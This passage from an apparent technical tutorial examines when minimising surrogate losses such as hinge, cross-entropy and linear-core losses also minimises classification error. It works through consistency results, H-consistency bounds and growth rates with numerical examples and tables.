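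Minimising the Crammer–Singer hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), does not always minimise errors. Suppose the class probabilities at some input are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If all the scores are equal, every margin is zero and the loss is 1 whichever class is true. The scores (1, 0, 0) correctly favour the most probable class, but their expected loss is higher. The loss is 0 when the first class is true, but when it isn't, the margin is −1 and the loss is 2, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

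No other scores do better than a tie. Let d be the lead of the highest score over the second highest, and p the probability of the class in front. The loss is at least 1 − d when that class is true and at least 1 + d when it is not, so the expected loss is at least

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 + d) = 1 + (1 − 2p)d

Since p is at most 0.4, the expected loss is above 1 whenever one class leads alone. It is also above 1 when two classes tie for the lead. For example, the scores (1, 1, 0) give 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. Only a three-way tie minimises the expected loss, and tied scores don't show that the first class is the most likely.

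The formula also explains why this problem arises only with three or more classes. If the most likely class has a probability p above 1/2, scoring it higher than the others lowers the expected loss, so minimising the Crammer–Singer loss also minimises errors. One of two classes always has a probability of at least 1/2, but with three or more, every class may have a probability below 1/2.

Replacing the hinge with a smooth function does not fix this. If we apply the logistic loss to the same margin, raising the first class's score above a tie by a small amount t increases the expected loss by about (0.6 − 0.4) × t/2 = 0.1t, so the tie remains best. Tewari and Bartlett show that the Crammer–Singer construction is inconsistent for every convex φ they consider, including those that are differentiable everywhere with a negative slope at zero.

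The failure of some surrogate losses to minimise errors has a geometric explanation. For each possible list of scores, plot a point whose coordinates are the losses if the first class is true, if the second is, and so on, then fill in the convex hull of these points. The class probabilities set the tilt of a plane, and minimising the expected loss means sliding the plane towards the origin until it just touches the set. At a sharp corner, planes with many different tilts touch the same point. The loss fails if some of those tilts correspond to different most-probable classes, because the point of contact is the same whichever of those classes is most probable. With two classes, a kink in φ at zero produces such a corner. For the Crammer–Singer loss with three classes, the corner is at (1, 1, 1), and the plane touches it whenever no class has a probability above 1/2.

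Weston and Watkins's version, which adds up a hinge term for each of the other classes, fails more subtly. At probabilities of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the scores (1, 1, 0) have the lowest expected loss, 1.45. The scores (2, 1, 0), which rank the classes correctly, have an expected loss of 1.55. The minimiser correctly puts the third class last but ties the other two. A smoother φ does help here, and Tewari and Bartlett show that squaring the hinge makes the loss consistent. PyTorch's multiclass hinge loss, which has the Weston–Watkins form, includes an option to square each term.

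Lee, Lin and Wahba's loss requires the scores to sum to zero and penalises high scores for the wrong classes. Minimising it also minimises errors even with the plain hinge, but this can fail with other functions that work for two classes. Tewari and Bartlett's example is φ(t) = max(1 − 2t, 2 − t, 0), which has a slope of −1 at zero but a kink at −1. With class probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the best scores under this loss are (1, 1, −2), which tie the two most probable classes. According to Tewari and Bartlett, Zhang proved that such failures cannot occur if φ is convex, differentiable for all t ≤ 0, and has a negative slope at zero.

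| Multiclass loss when the true class is y | With the hinge | With the squared hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer: φ(s_y − highest other score) | fails | fails |
| Weston–Watkins: sum of φ(s_y − s_k) over the other classes k | fails | passes |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba: sum of φ(−s_k) over the other classes k, scores sum to zero | passes | passes |
| True class only: φ(s_y), scores sum to zero | fails | fails |

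The loss in the last row fails because some classes can have zero probability. If only the first two of three classes occur, their scores can both rise without limit while the third falls to keep the sum at zero. The loss then reaches its minimum without separating the first two classes.

Minimising expected cross-entropy also minimises the expected number of errors, for any number of classes. As the previous section showed, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the most probable class then has the highest score. For three classes with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, one set of optimal scores is (0.29, 0, 0), with an expected loss of 1.089, compared with 1.099 when all three scores are equal. Softmax gives a class a probability of exactly zero only if its score is infinitely far below the highest. To cover this case, Zhang's *An Infinity-sample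 Theory for Multi-category Large Margin Classification* shifts the scores to make the highest zero and allows the others to be minus infinity.

The square loss on raw scores and the Brier loss pass too, since expected squared error is also lowest at the true class probabilities.

There are also multiclass versions of the ψ bound. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári derive them for several losses, cross-entropy among them, by reducing the calculation to one with two classes. For cross-entropy, a standard result gives a bound directly. Let q be the true class probabilities at some input and p the predicted ones. The excess cross-entropy there is the divergence KL(q‖p), and Pinsker's inequality states that this is at least half the square of the total difference Σ_k |q_k − p_k|. If the classifier predicts class b when class a is the likeliest, then p_b is at least p_a, so the excess error q_a − q_b is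 at most |q_a − p_a| + |q_b − p_b|, which is no more than the total difference. Averaging over the inputs gives

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

An excess cross-entropy of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.14, with a thousand classes as with two.

### How selective the test is

Checking a loss for classification calibration can reveal defects that are hard to see in its formula. For example, the Crammer–Singer loss can be minimised by a tie between classes instead of the right answer. But nearly all the usual losses pass the test. Cross-entropy, the Brier loss and the square loss pass for any number of classes, so the test doesn't help anyone choose between them. With two classes, the hinge, squared hinge and exponential losses pass as well.

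Even when minimising a surrogate loss does not minimise errors, the failure is not always serious. The Crammer–Singer loss, for example, goes wrong only at inputs where no class has a probability above one half. Such inputs are rare in a collection of photographs that almost everyone would label the same way, but they are much more common when predicting the next word of a sentence, because several words are often plausible.

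A good ψ is not enough reason to choose a loss. The sigmoid loss has ψ(θ) = θ, the same as the hinge loss, but it is almost flat for badly misclassified examples, so gradient descent would struggle with it for the same reason it struggles with squared error through a sigmoid. The theory assumes a low surrogate risk and does not address how hard it is to reach one.

Consistency also describes behaviour in the limit, and Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond Surrogates* that it does not describe how quickly a classifier gets there. They focus mainly on ranking and recommendation systems, where two test measures can both be consistent with the same surrogate and still diverge during training. For example, a model may get better at ordering items overall while its choices for the top of the list get worse.

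The proofs' most important assumption for choosing a loss is that the model can be any function, so its score at each input can be set separately. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and changing one of them changes the scores at many inputs.

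## What changes when the model cannot represent every function?

In a linear classifier, changing one weight may lower the loss at some inputs and raise it at others. The weights with the lowest average loss can therefore misclassify many inputs, even when other weights would classify every input correctly.

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, showed with artificial data that an inconsistent loss can produce a more accurate linear classifier than a consistent one. The data had ten classes and 100 features. They labelled it with a linear classifier, so a perfect linear classifier existed, and then trained new ones on 10,000 examples. Minimising the Crammer–Singer hinge loss, which is not consistent, gave an average test accuracy of 94.4% over five runs, compared with 87.5% for the one-vs-all logistic loss, which is consistent.

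The one-vs-all logistic loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It applies the two-class logistic loss to each class's score and adds up the results:

log(1 + e^(−s_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} log(1 + e^(s_k))

where y is the true class. Programmers often call this binary cross-entropy, but it is not the softmax cross-entropy that most classifiers use, and the difference turns out to matter here.

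### Eight points on a circle

More data would not have solved the problem. To prove this, Long and Servedio spaced eight points evenly around a circle of radius 1 and gave each point its own class. The points alternate between common ones, which hold 20% of the data each, and rare ones, which hold 5% each. A linear classifier can classify every point correctly by using each point's coordinates as the weights for its class. Each class then scores 1 at its own point and at most 0.71 at any other, so the right class always has the highest score.

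The linear classifier that minimises the one-vs-all logistic loss gets all four rare points wrong, so its error rate is 20%. Long and Servedio prove the same result for a quadratic loss, which is half the sum of the squared scores, minus the true class's score. Adding 1/2 to this loss gives half the square loss, so the result also holds for the square loss.

For the square loss, the best weights are each point's coordinates multiplied by twice its share of the data, which is 0.4 for a common class and 0.1 for a rare one. At a rare point, the right class scores 0.1 and each common neighbour scores 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.28, so the classifier picks a neighbour. The perfect classifier has a higher square loss because it gives neighbouring classes a score of 0.71 where their target is 0. The one-vs-all logistic loss also penalises a high score for a wrong class, even if the right class scores higher.

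The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. In the perfect classifier this lead is 0.29, so multiplying all the weights by 3.42 raises it to 1 and reduces the loss to zero. Any other classifier with zero loss is also perfect, because the loss on a misclassified example is at least 1.

This argument works for any model that can multiply its scores by a constant, including a deep network that outputs raw scores. Long and Servedio call the property realizable H-consistency, where H is the set of functions the model can represent. A loss has this property if, whenever some function in H makes no errors, driving the loss towards its minimum within H also drives the error rate to zero.

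Cross-entropy has the property for the same reason. Multiplying a perfect classifier's scores by a growing constant drives cross-entropy towards zero, while the loss on any misclassified example is at least log 2, because the true class has a probability of at most 1/2. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) lists the properties of several losses, and the table below adds the square loss.

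| Loss | Does minimising it over all functions minimise errors? | Does minimising it over linear classifiers find a perfect one if one exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | yes |
| Crammer–Singer hinge | not always | yes |
| One-vs-all logistic | yes | not always |
| Square | yes | not always |
| One-vs-all hinge | not always | not always |

### Changing the scores instead of the loss

Zhang and Agarwal point out that Long and Servedio's result is less paradoxical than it looks. If a perfect classifier exists, each input has one class with probability 1. The Crammer–Singer loss fails only at inputs where no class has a probability above 1/2, so it is consistent when a perfect classifier exists.

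They also argue that the one-vs-all losses fail because of the scores people combine them with. One-vs-all training tries to make each class's score positive on that class and negative elsewhere. A linear score changes sign along a single straight boundary, but the region where a class wins is usually a polygon with several sides (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Zhang and Agarwal therefore replace the linear scores g_y(x) with

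f_y(x) = g_y(x) − max_{k≠y} g_k(x)

The new score for class y is positive exactly where y has the highest linear score. The model has the same number of weights as before and makes the same predictions as a linear classifier with scores g. Zhang and Agarwal prove that minimising a one-vs-all logistic or hinge loss over these new scores finds a perfect linear classifier if one exists. In an artificial problem with four classes and two features, using the new scores raised the accuracy of the logistic version from 88.6% to 98.6%.

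The new score for class y is the margin that y would have if it were the true class. The scores therefore include the comparison between classes that cross-entropy already makes in the loss. This change also makes the training problem non-convex, and training took two to three times as long as with cross-entropy or the Crammer–Singer loss. The new scores improved accuracy on all seven real datasets with the hinge loss and on five of them with the logistic loss. Zhang and Agarwal do not particularly recommend the method, because cross-entropy and the Crammer–Singer loss generally gave comparable results in less time.

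This is a reason to prefer cross-entropy to a one-vs-all loss when training a linear classifier, for example on frozen features from a larger network. On Sensorless, one of the seven datasets, cross-entropy reached 83% accuracy and the ordinary one-vs-all logistic loss reached 65%. But one-vs-all did better on Covertype (69.4% to 66.1%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs (40.7% to 40.0%). No linear classifier in the comparison came close to perfect accuracy on either of these two, so realizable H-consistency gives no guarantee there. A deep network may be able to learn the bent boundaries itself, in which case the choice between the two losses should matter less.

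### When no linear classifier is perfect

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, studied linear classifiers with two classes when some errors are unavoidable. They began with an example in which every convex surrogate fails. Here is a version with numbers:

| Position x | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1 | 45% |
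| −0.01 | −1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |
| −1 | +1 | 5% |

Predicting the sign of x is wrong for only 10% of the data. By symmetry the best intercept is zero, so we need only consider scores of the form wx. As w rises from zero, the average of a loss φ changes at the rate

φ′(0) × (0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 1) = −0.091 φ′(0)

A convex, classification-calibrated loss has a negative slope at zero, so the average loss rises as w increases from zero. The best w is therefore negative, which gives the wrong prediction for 90% of the data. With the hinge loss, the best w is −1 and the average loss is 0.909. The logistic loss fails in the same way. The few distant points outweigh the many near the boundary because changing w changes the distant points' scores 100 times as much.

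To rule out such cases, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that most points are on the correct side of some boundary and more than a distance M from it. If the remaining points make up a fraction ν of the total and every input has length at most 1, the linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss has an error rate of at most ν(1 + 1/M).

To prove this, we scale the good classifier's weights so that a correct point at distance M has a margin of 1. Its scores then lie between −B and B, so each exceptional point has a hinge loss of at most B + 1 and the rest have none. Its average hinge loss is therefore at most ν(B + 1), and the minimiser's is no higher. Since the error rate never exceeds the average hinge loss, the minimiser's error rate is also at most ν(B + 1). If ν is 1% and M is 0.1, the error rate is at most 11%. In the example above, ν is 0.1 and M is 0.01, so the bound is 10.1, which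 doesn't rule out any error rate.

No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of two. For each convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data on which the minimiser's error rate is at least ν(B + 1)/2, or 1/2 if that is smaller.

For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the worst-case error grows with B² instead of B, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The squared hinge loss behaves similarly, with a worst case of at least ν(B − 1)²/128, up to a ceiling of 1/8. If ν is 0.005% and B is 500, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 2.5%, while the squared hinge loss can lead to 9.7%. For the exponential loss, the worst case grows exponentially with B. For the logistic loss, the paper gives a lower bound that grows in proportion to B, as for the hinge loss, but no matching upper bound.

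Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the hinge loss is "the loss of choice" for classification, but a worst-case analysis can't show that. Their formulas prove the squared hinge loss worse than the hinge loss only when B is above about 130, which means the margin M is less than 1% of the maximum input length. They also chose the data to be as unfavourable as possible. Such data may be uncommon, since the square loss did about as well as the hinge loss on real problems in Rifkin's experiments.

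### A bound for a particular hypothesis set

Ben-David and colleagues' guarantee depends on a margin. A more general approach is to compare a trained classifier with the best one that the same model could represent. For a function h in the hypothesis set H, let R(h) be its surrogate risk and E(h) its error rate. Let R\*(H) and E\*(H) be the lowest values that any function in H can reach. We would like a bound of the form

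E(h) − E\*(H) ≤ Γ(R(h) − R\*(H))

where Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The example with four points shows that this is impossible in general. The line that minimises the hinge loss makes the right side Γ(0) = 0, but the left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The bound needs another term because a single function has to serve all inputs, and what suits one input may not suit another. The minimizability gap measures the cost of this compromise:

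G(H) = R\*(H) − average over x of the lowest expected loss that any function in H can reach at x

We must choose one function from H for all inputs in the first term, but may choose a different one at each input in the second. The gap is never negative, and for the losses in this section it is zero if H contains every function. The table gives the gap for linear functions in the example.

| | Hinge loss | Zero-one loss |
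|---|---|---|
| Lowest average with one line for all points | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| Lowest average with a separate line for each point | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizability gap | 0.909 | 0.1 |

An H-consistency bound includes the gap for each loss, with G₀₁ for the zero-one loss:

E(h) − E\*(H) + G₀₁(H) ≤ Γ(R(h) − R\*(H) + G(H))

For the hinge loss and unrestricted linear functions, Γ(t) = t. For the minimiser in the example, the left side of the bound is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the right side is 0 + 0.909 = 0.909, so the bound holds and is almost exact.

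The gap can be smaller than the approximation error, which is R\*(H) minus the lowest risk that any function, in H or not, can reach. Suppose a model can represent every function whose scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and each input has only one possible label. The model's hinge loss is then at least 0.5 at every input, while an unrestricted function can reach zero, so the approximation error is 0.5. But the gap is zero, because a single function in H reaches 0.5 at every input.

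In this case an H-consistency bound is much better than the ψ bound in the previous section. The ψ bound compares the classifier with the best of all functions. With an excess hinge loss of 0.5, it allows an excess error of up to 50%. For the restricted model, Γ(t) = 2t and both gaps are zero, so a classifier that reaches the lowest possible hinge loss makes no errors.

Zhong derives bounds of this kind for two-class linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. For example, if a linear model's intercept is at most c in absolute value, the hinge loss has Γ(t) = t/min(c, 1). The limit matters because the score equals the intercept when all the features are zero.

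### Cross-entropy and its relatives

Mao and colleagues proved the first H-consistency bounds for cross-entropy, as part of a family that they call comp-sum losses. The name refers to the composition of one function with a sum of others. The sum compares the true class's score with every other score:

u = Σ_{k≠y} exp(s_k − s_y)

The loss is ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ) for τ ≥ 0, except at τ = 1, where it is log(1 + u). Since 1 + u = 1/p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class, every loss in the family depends only on p. The last column below uses the first section's example, in which the scores are (2, 1, 0) and the second class is true.

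| τ | Name | Loss | Value at p ≈ 0.245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | 1/p − 1 | 3.09 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | −log p | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5 | 2(1 − √p) | 1.01 |
| 2 | Mean absolute error | 1 − p | 0.76 |

Between τ = 1 and τ = 2, the family is generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, with q = τ − 1. Increasing τ reduces the penalty for giving the true class a very low probability. At p = 0.001, the sum-exponential loss is 999, cross-entropy is 6.9 and mean absolute error is just under 1.

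Mao and colleagues assume that H is symmetric and complete. Symmetric means that the model draws each class's score from the same set of functions. Complete means that, at any given input, the model can give any class any score. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy satisfies

E(h) − E\*(H) + G₀₁(H) ≤ √(2 × (R(h) − R\*(H) + G(H)))

The square root simplifies the exact Γ, which is the inverse of the logistic loss's ψ from the previous section. When τ is between 0 and 1, this Γ is provably the smallest that works for all distributions. For τ above 1, Γ also depends on the number of classes.

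Zhong's thesis brings these results together with bounds for other losses. With more than two classes, any bound for the Crammer–Singer hinge loss that holds for all data must allow an excess error of at least 1/2, even for a classifier with the lowest surrogate risk in H, so no such bound is useful. Zhong proves a bound for data that some function in H classifies perfectly, which agrees with Long and Servedio's result.

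### What the bounds leave unknown

The completeness assumption is easy to satisfy. A network meets it if its last layer adds an unrestricted bias to each class's score, because the bias alone can move the score to any value. A model made up of only these biases also meets it, even though it gives every email the same scores. The bound has the same Γ for that model as for a large network, so the network's advantage appears only in the gaps and the best values within H.

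For a complete and symmetric hypothesis set, the bound for cross-entropy also adds nothing to the previous section's bound on the excess error, √(2 × excess cross-entropy). With such a set, the model can produce any list of scores at a single input, so the lowest loss it can reach there is the lowest that any function can reach. R\*(H) then cancels out, leaving the earlier bound. H-consistency bounds add something new when the model's scores have limits, and Zhong extends the multiclass results to such models. But the limits must be fairly tight to make a difference. With two classes and the logistic loss, limiting a linear model's intercept to 5 leaves Γ unchanged for all values up to 0.987.

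The gap is also hard to measure for a real network. We would need to know the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach, and the true class probabilities at every input. Photo datasets usually have only one label per photo, which doesn't reveal those probabilities. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the model and the data "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize".

A weaker bound avoids the gap. For a complete and symmetric set, the expression inside Γ is never more than the cross-entropy, which a developer can estimate from a test set. If the cross-entropy is 0.1, the excess error is at most √0.2, or 45%. But the cross-entropy on each misclassified example is at least log 2, so the error rate is at most 0.1/0.693, or 14%. A developer with a labelled test set can also count the errors directly.

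An H-consistency bound applies to any classifier that training produces, but it does not limit how far that classifier's loss is above the minimum. Mao and colleagues also give a bound for finite training sets, which assumes that training finds the function in H with the lowest average training loss. This assumption is realistic for a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy, but not for a deep network.

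Mean absolute error has a linear Γ, so near zero its bound is smaller than the square-root bound for cross-entropy. Yet when Mao and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 9.0% with mean absolute error and 70.9% with cross-entropy. They attribute the difference partly to the number of classes, which multiplies Γ for mean absolute error, but they also found mean absolute error difficult to optimise. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score has size p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that class. In an untrained network with 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so the gradient is also about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy.

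## How fast does a lower training loss become a lower error rate?

The bounds in the last two sections all limit the excess error to at most Γ(t), where t is the excess surrogate loss (plus the minimizability gap if the model is restricted). Good training makes t small, so the behaviour of Γ near zero, called the growth rate of the bound, matters most.

The rate is linear for the hinge loss with two classes, where Γ(t) = t, and square-root for cross-entropy, where Γ(t) is about √(2t). To lower the bound on the excess error from 10% to 1%, training must therefore reduce the excess hinge loss tenfold or the excess cross-entropy a hundredfold.

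### Piecewise-linear and smooth losses

Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, showed that these two rates are typical of two broad kinds of loss. One kind is piecewise-linear losses, such as the hinge loss, whose graphs consist of straight segments. They proved that every convex, piecewise-linear loss that is consistent for the task has a linear rate. The result covers any task with a finite list of possible predictions, including ranking.

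Their second theorem covers losses whose gradient never changes abruptly and that curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola in each small region. For these losses, Γ(t) is at least a constant times √t when t is small. The logistic, exponential and square losses qualify. The exponential loss flattens out at large margins, so no single parabola works for the whole curve, but the parabola can differ between regions.

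The Crammer–Singer and Weston–Watkins hinge losses are piecewise linear but not consistent for the error rate, so the linear rate does not apply to them there. Frongillo and Waggoner note that every piecewise linear loss is consistent for some task, and that the linear rate applies to that task. For example, two losses commonly used for ordinary multiclass problems are suited instead to problems where the classifier may decline to answer. Lee, Lin and Wahba's version of the hinge loss is consistent for the error rate and has a linear rate.

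A linear rate need not mean faster learning (see the section on consistency). With n training examples, the excess loss typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a smooth loss but only 1/√n for a piecewise-linear one, which cancels the advantage of the linear rate. Frongillo and Waggoner cite earlier work by Mahdavi and colleagues that found the same trade-off for smoothed versions of the hinge loss. Making the loss smoother caused its excess to shrink faster but weakened the resulting guarantee. Another analysis ranked the hinge loss strictly above the logistic and exponential losses, but it assumed that the excess shrinks equally fast for all three.

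### Why curvature leads to a square root

Frongillo and Waggoner's second theorem shows that the rate for smooth losses is no better than a square root. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that smooth losses achieve this rate. With two classes, their theorem applies to any convex margin loss φ with a continuous second derivative, a negative slope at zero and positive curvature at zero. The model must be able to give any score to any single input.

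The reason lies in what happens near a tie. Let θ be the difference between the two class probabilities at some input, and let s be the score in favour of the likelier class. For small s, the expected loss is approximately

φ(0) + θφ′(0)s + ½φ″(0)s²

The middle term lowers the loss as s grows, and the last term raises it. The best score is −θφ′(0)/φ″(0), which is proportional to θ. The loss there is lower than at zero by

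θ² φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0))

A classifier that picks the wrong class can't have a lower expected loss than it would with a score of zero, so this difference is the least extra loss its mistake can add. The formula gives θ²/2 for the logistic loss, which has a slope of −1/2 and a curvature of 1/4, and θ² for the square loss. These are the small-θ values of the ψ-transform from the section on consistency.

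Suppose 51% of emails with some wording are spam, so θ = 0.02. Under the logistic loss, a score of 0.04 minimizes the expected loss, and a wrong prediction can exceed that minimum by as little as 0.0002. The hinge loss is linear until the margin reaches 1, so the expected loss keeps falling at the rate θ up to a score of 1. A wrong prediction then exceeds the minimum by at least 0.02, a hundred times as much.

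Mao and colleagues prove the same result for comp-sum losses, the family that depends only on the softmax probability p of the true class. The loss must be a convex, decreasing function of p with positive curvature for p up to 1/2. Cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 meet these conditions. Mean absolute error, 1 − p, has no curvature in p and has a linear rate. It is smooth but not convex in the scores. The sigmoid loss for two classes also has a linear rate and is smooth but not convex in the scores.

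### Combining smoothness with a linear rate

In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) constructed a smooth, convex loss with a linear rate for every task with a finite list of predictions. According to the paper, researchers had come to believe that no convex loss could be smooth and also have a linear rate.

Their starting point is a recipe called the Fenchel–Young loss, which turns a convex function Ω of the class probabilities into a convex loss:

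L = Ω(one-hot label) + max over p of (Σ_k p_k s_k − Ω(p)) − s_y

where y is the true class. If Ω(p) = Σ_k p_k log p_k, this is cross-entropy. Cao and colleagues subtract from Ω the lowest error rate possible at those probabilities, which is 1 − max_k p_k. The lowest expected loss at each input then becomes the entropy plus the lowest error rate. With two classes, the added term is (1 − θ)/2, so a wrong prediction costs at least θ/2 more than the best score does. The excess error is therefore at most twice the excess loss. The entropy part of Ω keeps the loss smooth.

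The scores still give estimates of the class probabilities, but with more than two classes the user can't just pick the class with the highest score. The guarantee depends on a special prediction rule that comes with the loss.

*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a more direct construction. The loss is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, with a smooth tail attached at each end. The tails come from a convex function Φ with a positive slope at zero, rescaled so that the slopes match where the pieces meet.

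| Margin | General formula | With Φ(u) = log(1 + e^u) |
|---|---|---|
| m < −1 | Φ(−1 − m)/Φ′(0) + 2 | 2 log(1 + e^(−1−m)) + 2 |
| −1 ≤ m ≤ 1 | 1 + Φ(0)/Φ′(0) − m | 1 + 2 log 2 − m |
| m > 1 | Φ(1 − m)/Φ′(0) | 2 log(1 + e^(1−m)) |

Half of the loss in the last column is exactly what Cao and colleagues' recipe gives for two classes when it starts from cross-entropy.

On the straight part, the expected loss is φ(0) − θs, so a score of 1 lowers it by θ compared with a score of 0, as with the hinge loss. The excess error is therefore at most the excess loss. The square-root theorem doesn't apply here because it requires positive curvature at zero, and the linear-core loss has no curvature there. If the straight part runs from −w to w instead, the bound becomes the excess loss divided by w, which is too weak to be of much use when w is very small.

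This argument does not depend on the tails. Mohri and Zhong say that rounding off the corner of the hinge loss generally weakens its bound to a square root, but this happens only if the rounding reaches a margin of zero. A hinge loss rounded only between margins of 0.5 and 1.5 is also smooth, and it still guarantees that the excess error is at most twice the excess loss.

### A problem with more than two classes

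For multiclass problems, Mohri and Zhong sum the linear-core loss over the true class's margins against each other class, as Weston and Watkins do with the hinge. They state that the linear bound still holds, but to prove it they assume that one list of scores can give every pair of classes its ideal margin, which is impossible in general.

With the logistic tails, the ideal margin between two classes with probabilities p > q is 1 + log(p/q). If three classes have probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the first should lead the second by 1.12, the second should lead the third by 1.98, and the first should lead the third by 2.10. No set of scores can meet all three targets, because the first two leads add up to 3.10.

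The bound itself fails in this example:

| Class probabilities | Lowest expected loss | Lowest expected loss with the first two classes tied | Difference | Excess error from picking the second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 3.930 | 3.948 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| (0.43, 0.42, 0.15) | 3.948 | 3.948 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |

If a classifier breaks the tie in favour of the second class, its excess error in the first row is 0.05 and its excess loss is 0.018. In the second row, the excess error is five times smaller and the excess loss is about 25 times smaller, so the excess error scales as the square root of the excess loss. This happens because the margins over the third class lie in the curved tails, where curvature has the same effect as curvature at zero with two classes. The loss still ranks the classes correctly at its minimum, where the scores in the first row are (2.34, 1.76,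 0), but this simple formula gives a linear rate only for two classes.

### Tests of the linear-core loss

Mohri and Zhong first confirmed the algebra behind the two-class rate by calculation, without training a classifier. They computed the exact excess loss and excess error for a biased coin that lands on one side with probability 1/2 + δ, with δ between 0.0001 and 0.1. Excess error was proportional to excess loss for the linear-core loss, while the logistic loss showed the square-root pattern. When the core was only 0.00001 wide on each side of zero, the linear-core loss behaved like the logistic loss.

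They also trained a two-class model on artificial data with a fixed learning rate. The linear-core loss settled close to its minimum, while the hinge loss kept fluctuating. The usual remedy is to shrink the learning rate during training, so the test exaggerates the practical difference.

The third test used CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels. Mohri and Zhong made ambiguous images more likely to receive a wrong label, to imitate human mistakes. They trained an 18-layer network for 50 epochs (passes through the data), using a version of the loss that is straight for all margins below 1. The table shows test accuracy.

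| Share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, best q | Linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 39.9% |

At 40% noise, the linear-core loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6 percentage points. Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to its constant gradient below a margin of 1, which stops the network from making fine adjustments to fit mislabelled images. They may be right, but the comparison did not include the Weston–Watkins hinge loss, which has the same constant gradient. The step size may also have mattered. When all ten scores are equal, the gradient for the true class's score has size 9 under the summed linear-core loss and 0.9 under cross-entropy, yet the paper describes a single learning rate schedule. Whatever the cause, a result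 with ten classes is not evidence that a linear rate helps.

The largest gains came in labelling whole sequences, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. On a tag set artificially enlarged to 4,000 tags, a model based on the language network BERT reached 83% accuracy in 5.1 seconds with the linear-core loss and in 78.7 seconds with a conditional random field, a standard method for this task. The speedup came from sampling pairs of labels instead of computing over all pairs, so ordinary classifiers would not get it.

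### Can the bounds rank losses?

The common smooth losses share a square-root rate, so Mao and colleagues look for other differences between the bounds, such as how they depend on the number of classes, n. The bound is √(2n^q t) for generalised cross-entropy and nt for mean absolute error. Cross-entropy is the case q = 0, so its bound does not depend on n. The table gives the largest excess error each bound allows when t is 0.01.

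| Classes | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.80 | no limit |

As usual, an excess of 0.01 in these columns is harder to reach under some losses than others. We can avoid this problem by considering a classifier that has already reached the lowest loss its model allows. Then t is the minimizability gap, and we can insert each loss's gap into its bound to see which bound is smallest.

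Mao and colleagues compare the gaps for data in which each input has only one possible label. Let r be the lowest average sum-exponential loss, 1/p − 1, that the model can reach. If the model's scores can range widely, the gap is at most about r for the sum-exponential loss, log(1 + r) for cross-entropy and 2(1 − 1/√(1 + r)) for generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5. When r = 1, these limits are 1, 0.69 and 0.59, so a larger q seems better. When r = 0.01, the limits are within 1% of each other, and the number of classes determines which loss has the smaller bound on the excess error. With 1,000 classes, that bound is then 0.14 for cross-entropy and 0.79 for generalised cross-entropy.

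They conclude that cross-entropy is the best choice in this family when the gaps are small, which "can partly explain its widespread practical application". That explanation is doubtful, because the field adopted cross-entropy decades before anyone derived these bounds. The conclusion is also weak as advice. It ranks losses by upper limits on their errors, calculated from upper limits on their gaps, so a loss with a larger limit may still produce a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

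The comparison also covers only one family of losses. Mao and colleagues list considerations for and against choosing piecewise-linear losses over smooth ones. The hinge loss has the better rate, but smooth losses are easier to optimise. The general bound for piecewise-linear losses also contains the approximation error, which is at least as large as the gap in the bound for smooth losses. The theory does not determine how to weigh these considerations.

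### When the classes are easy to tell apart

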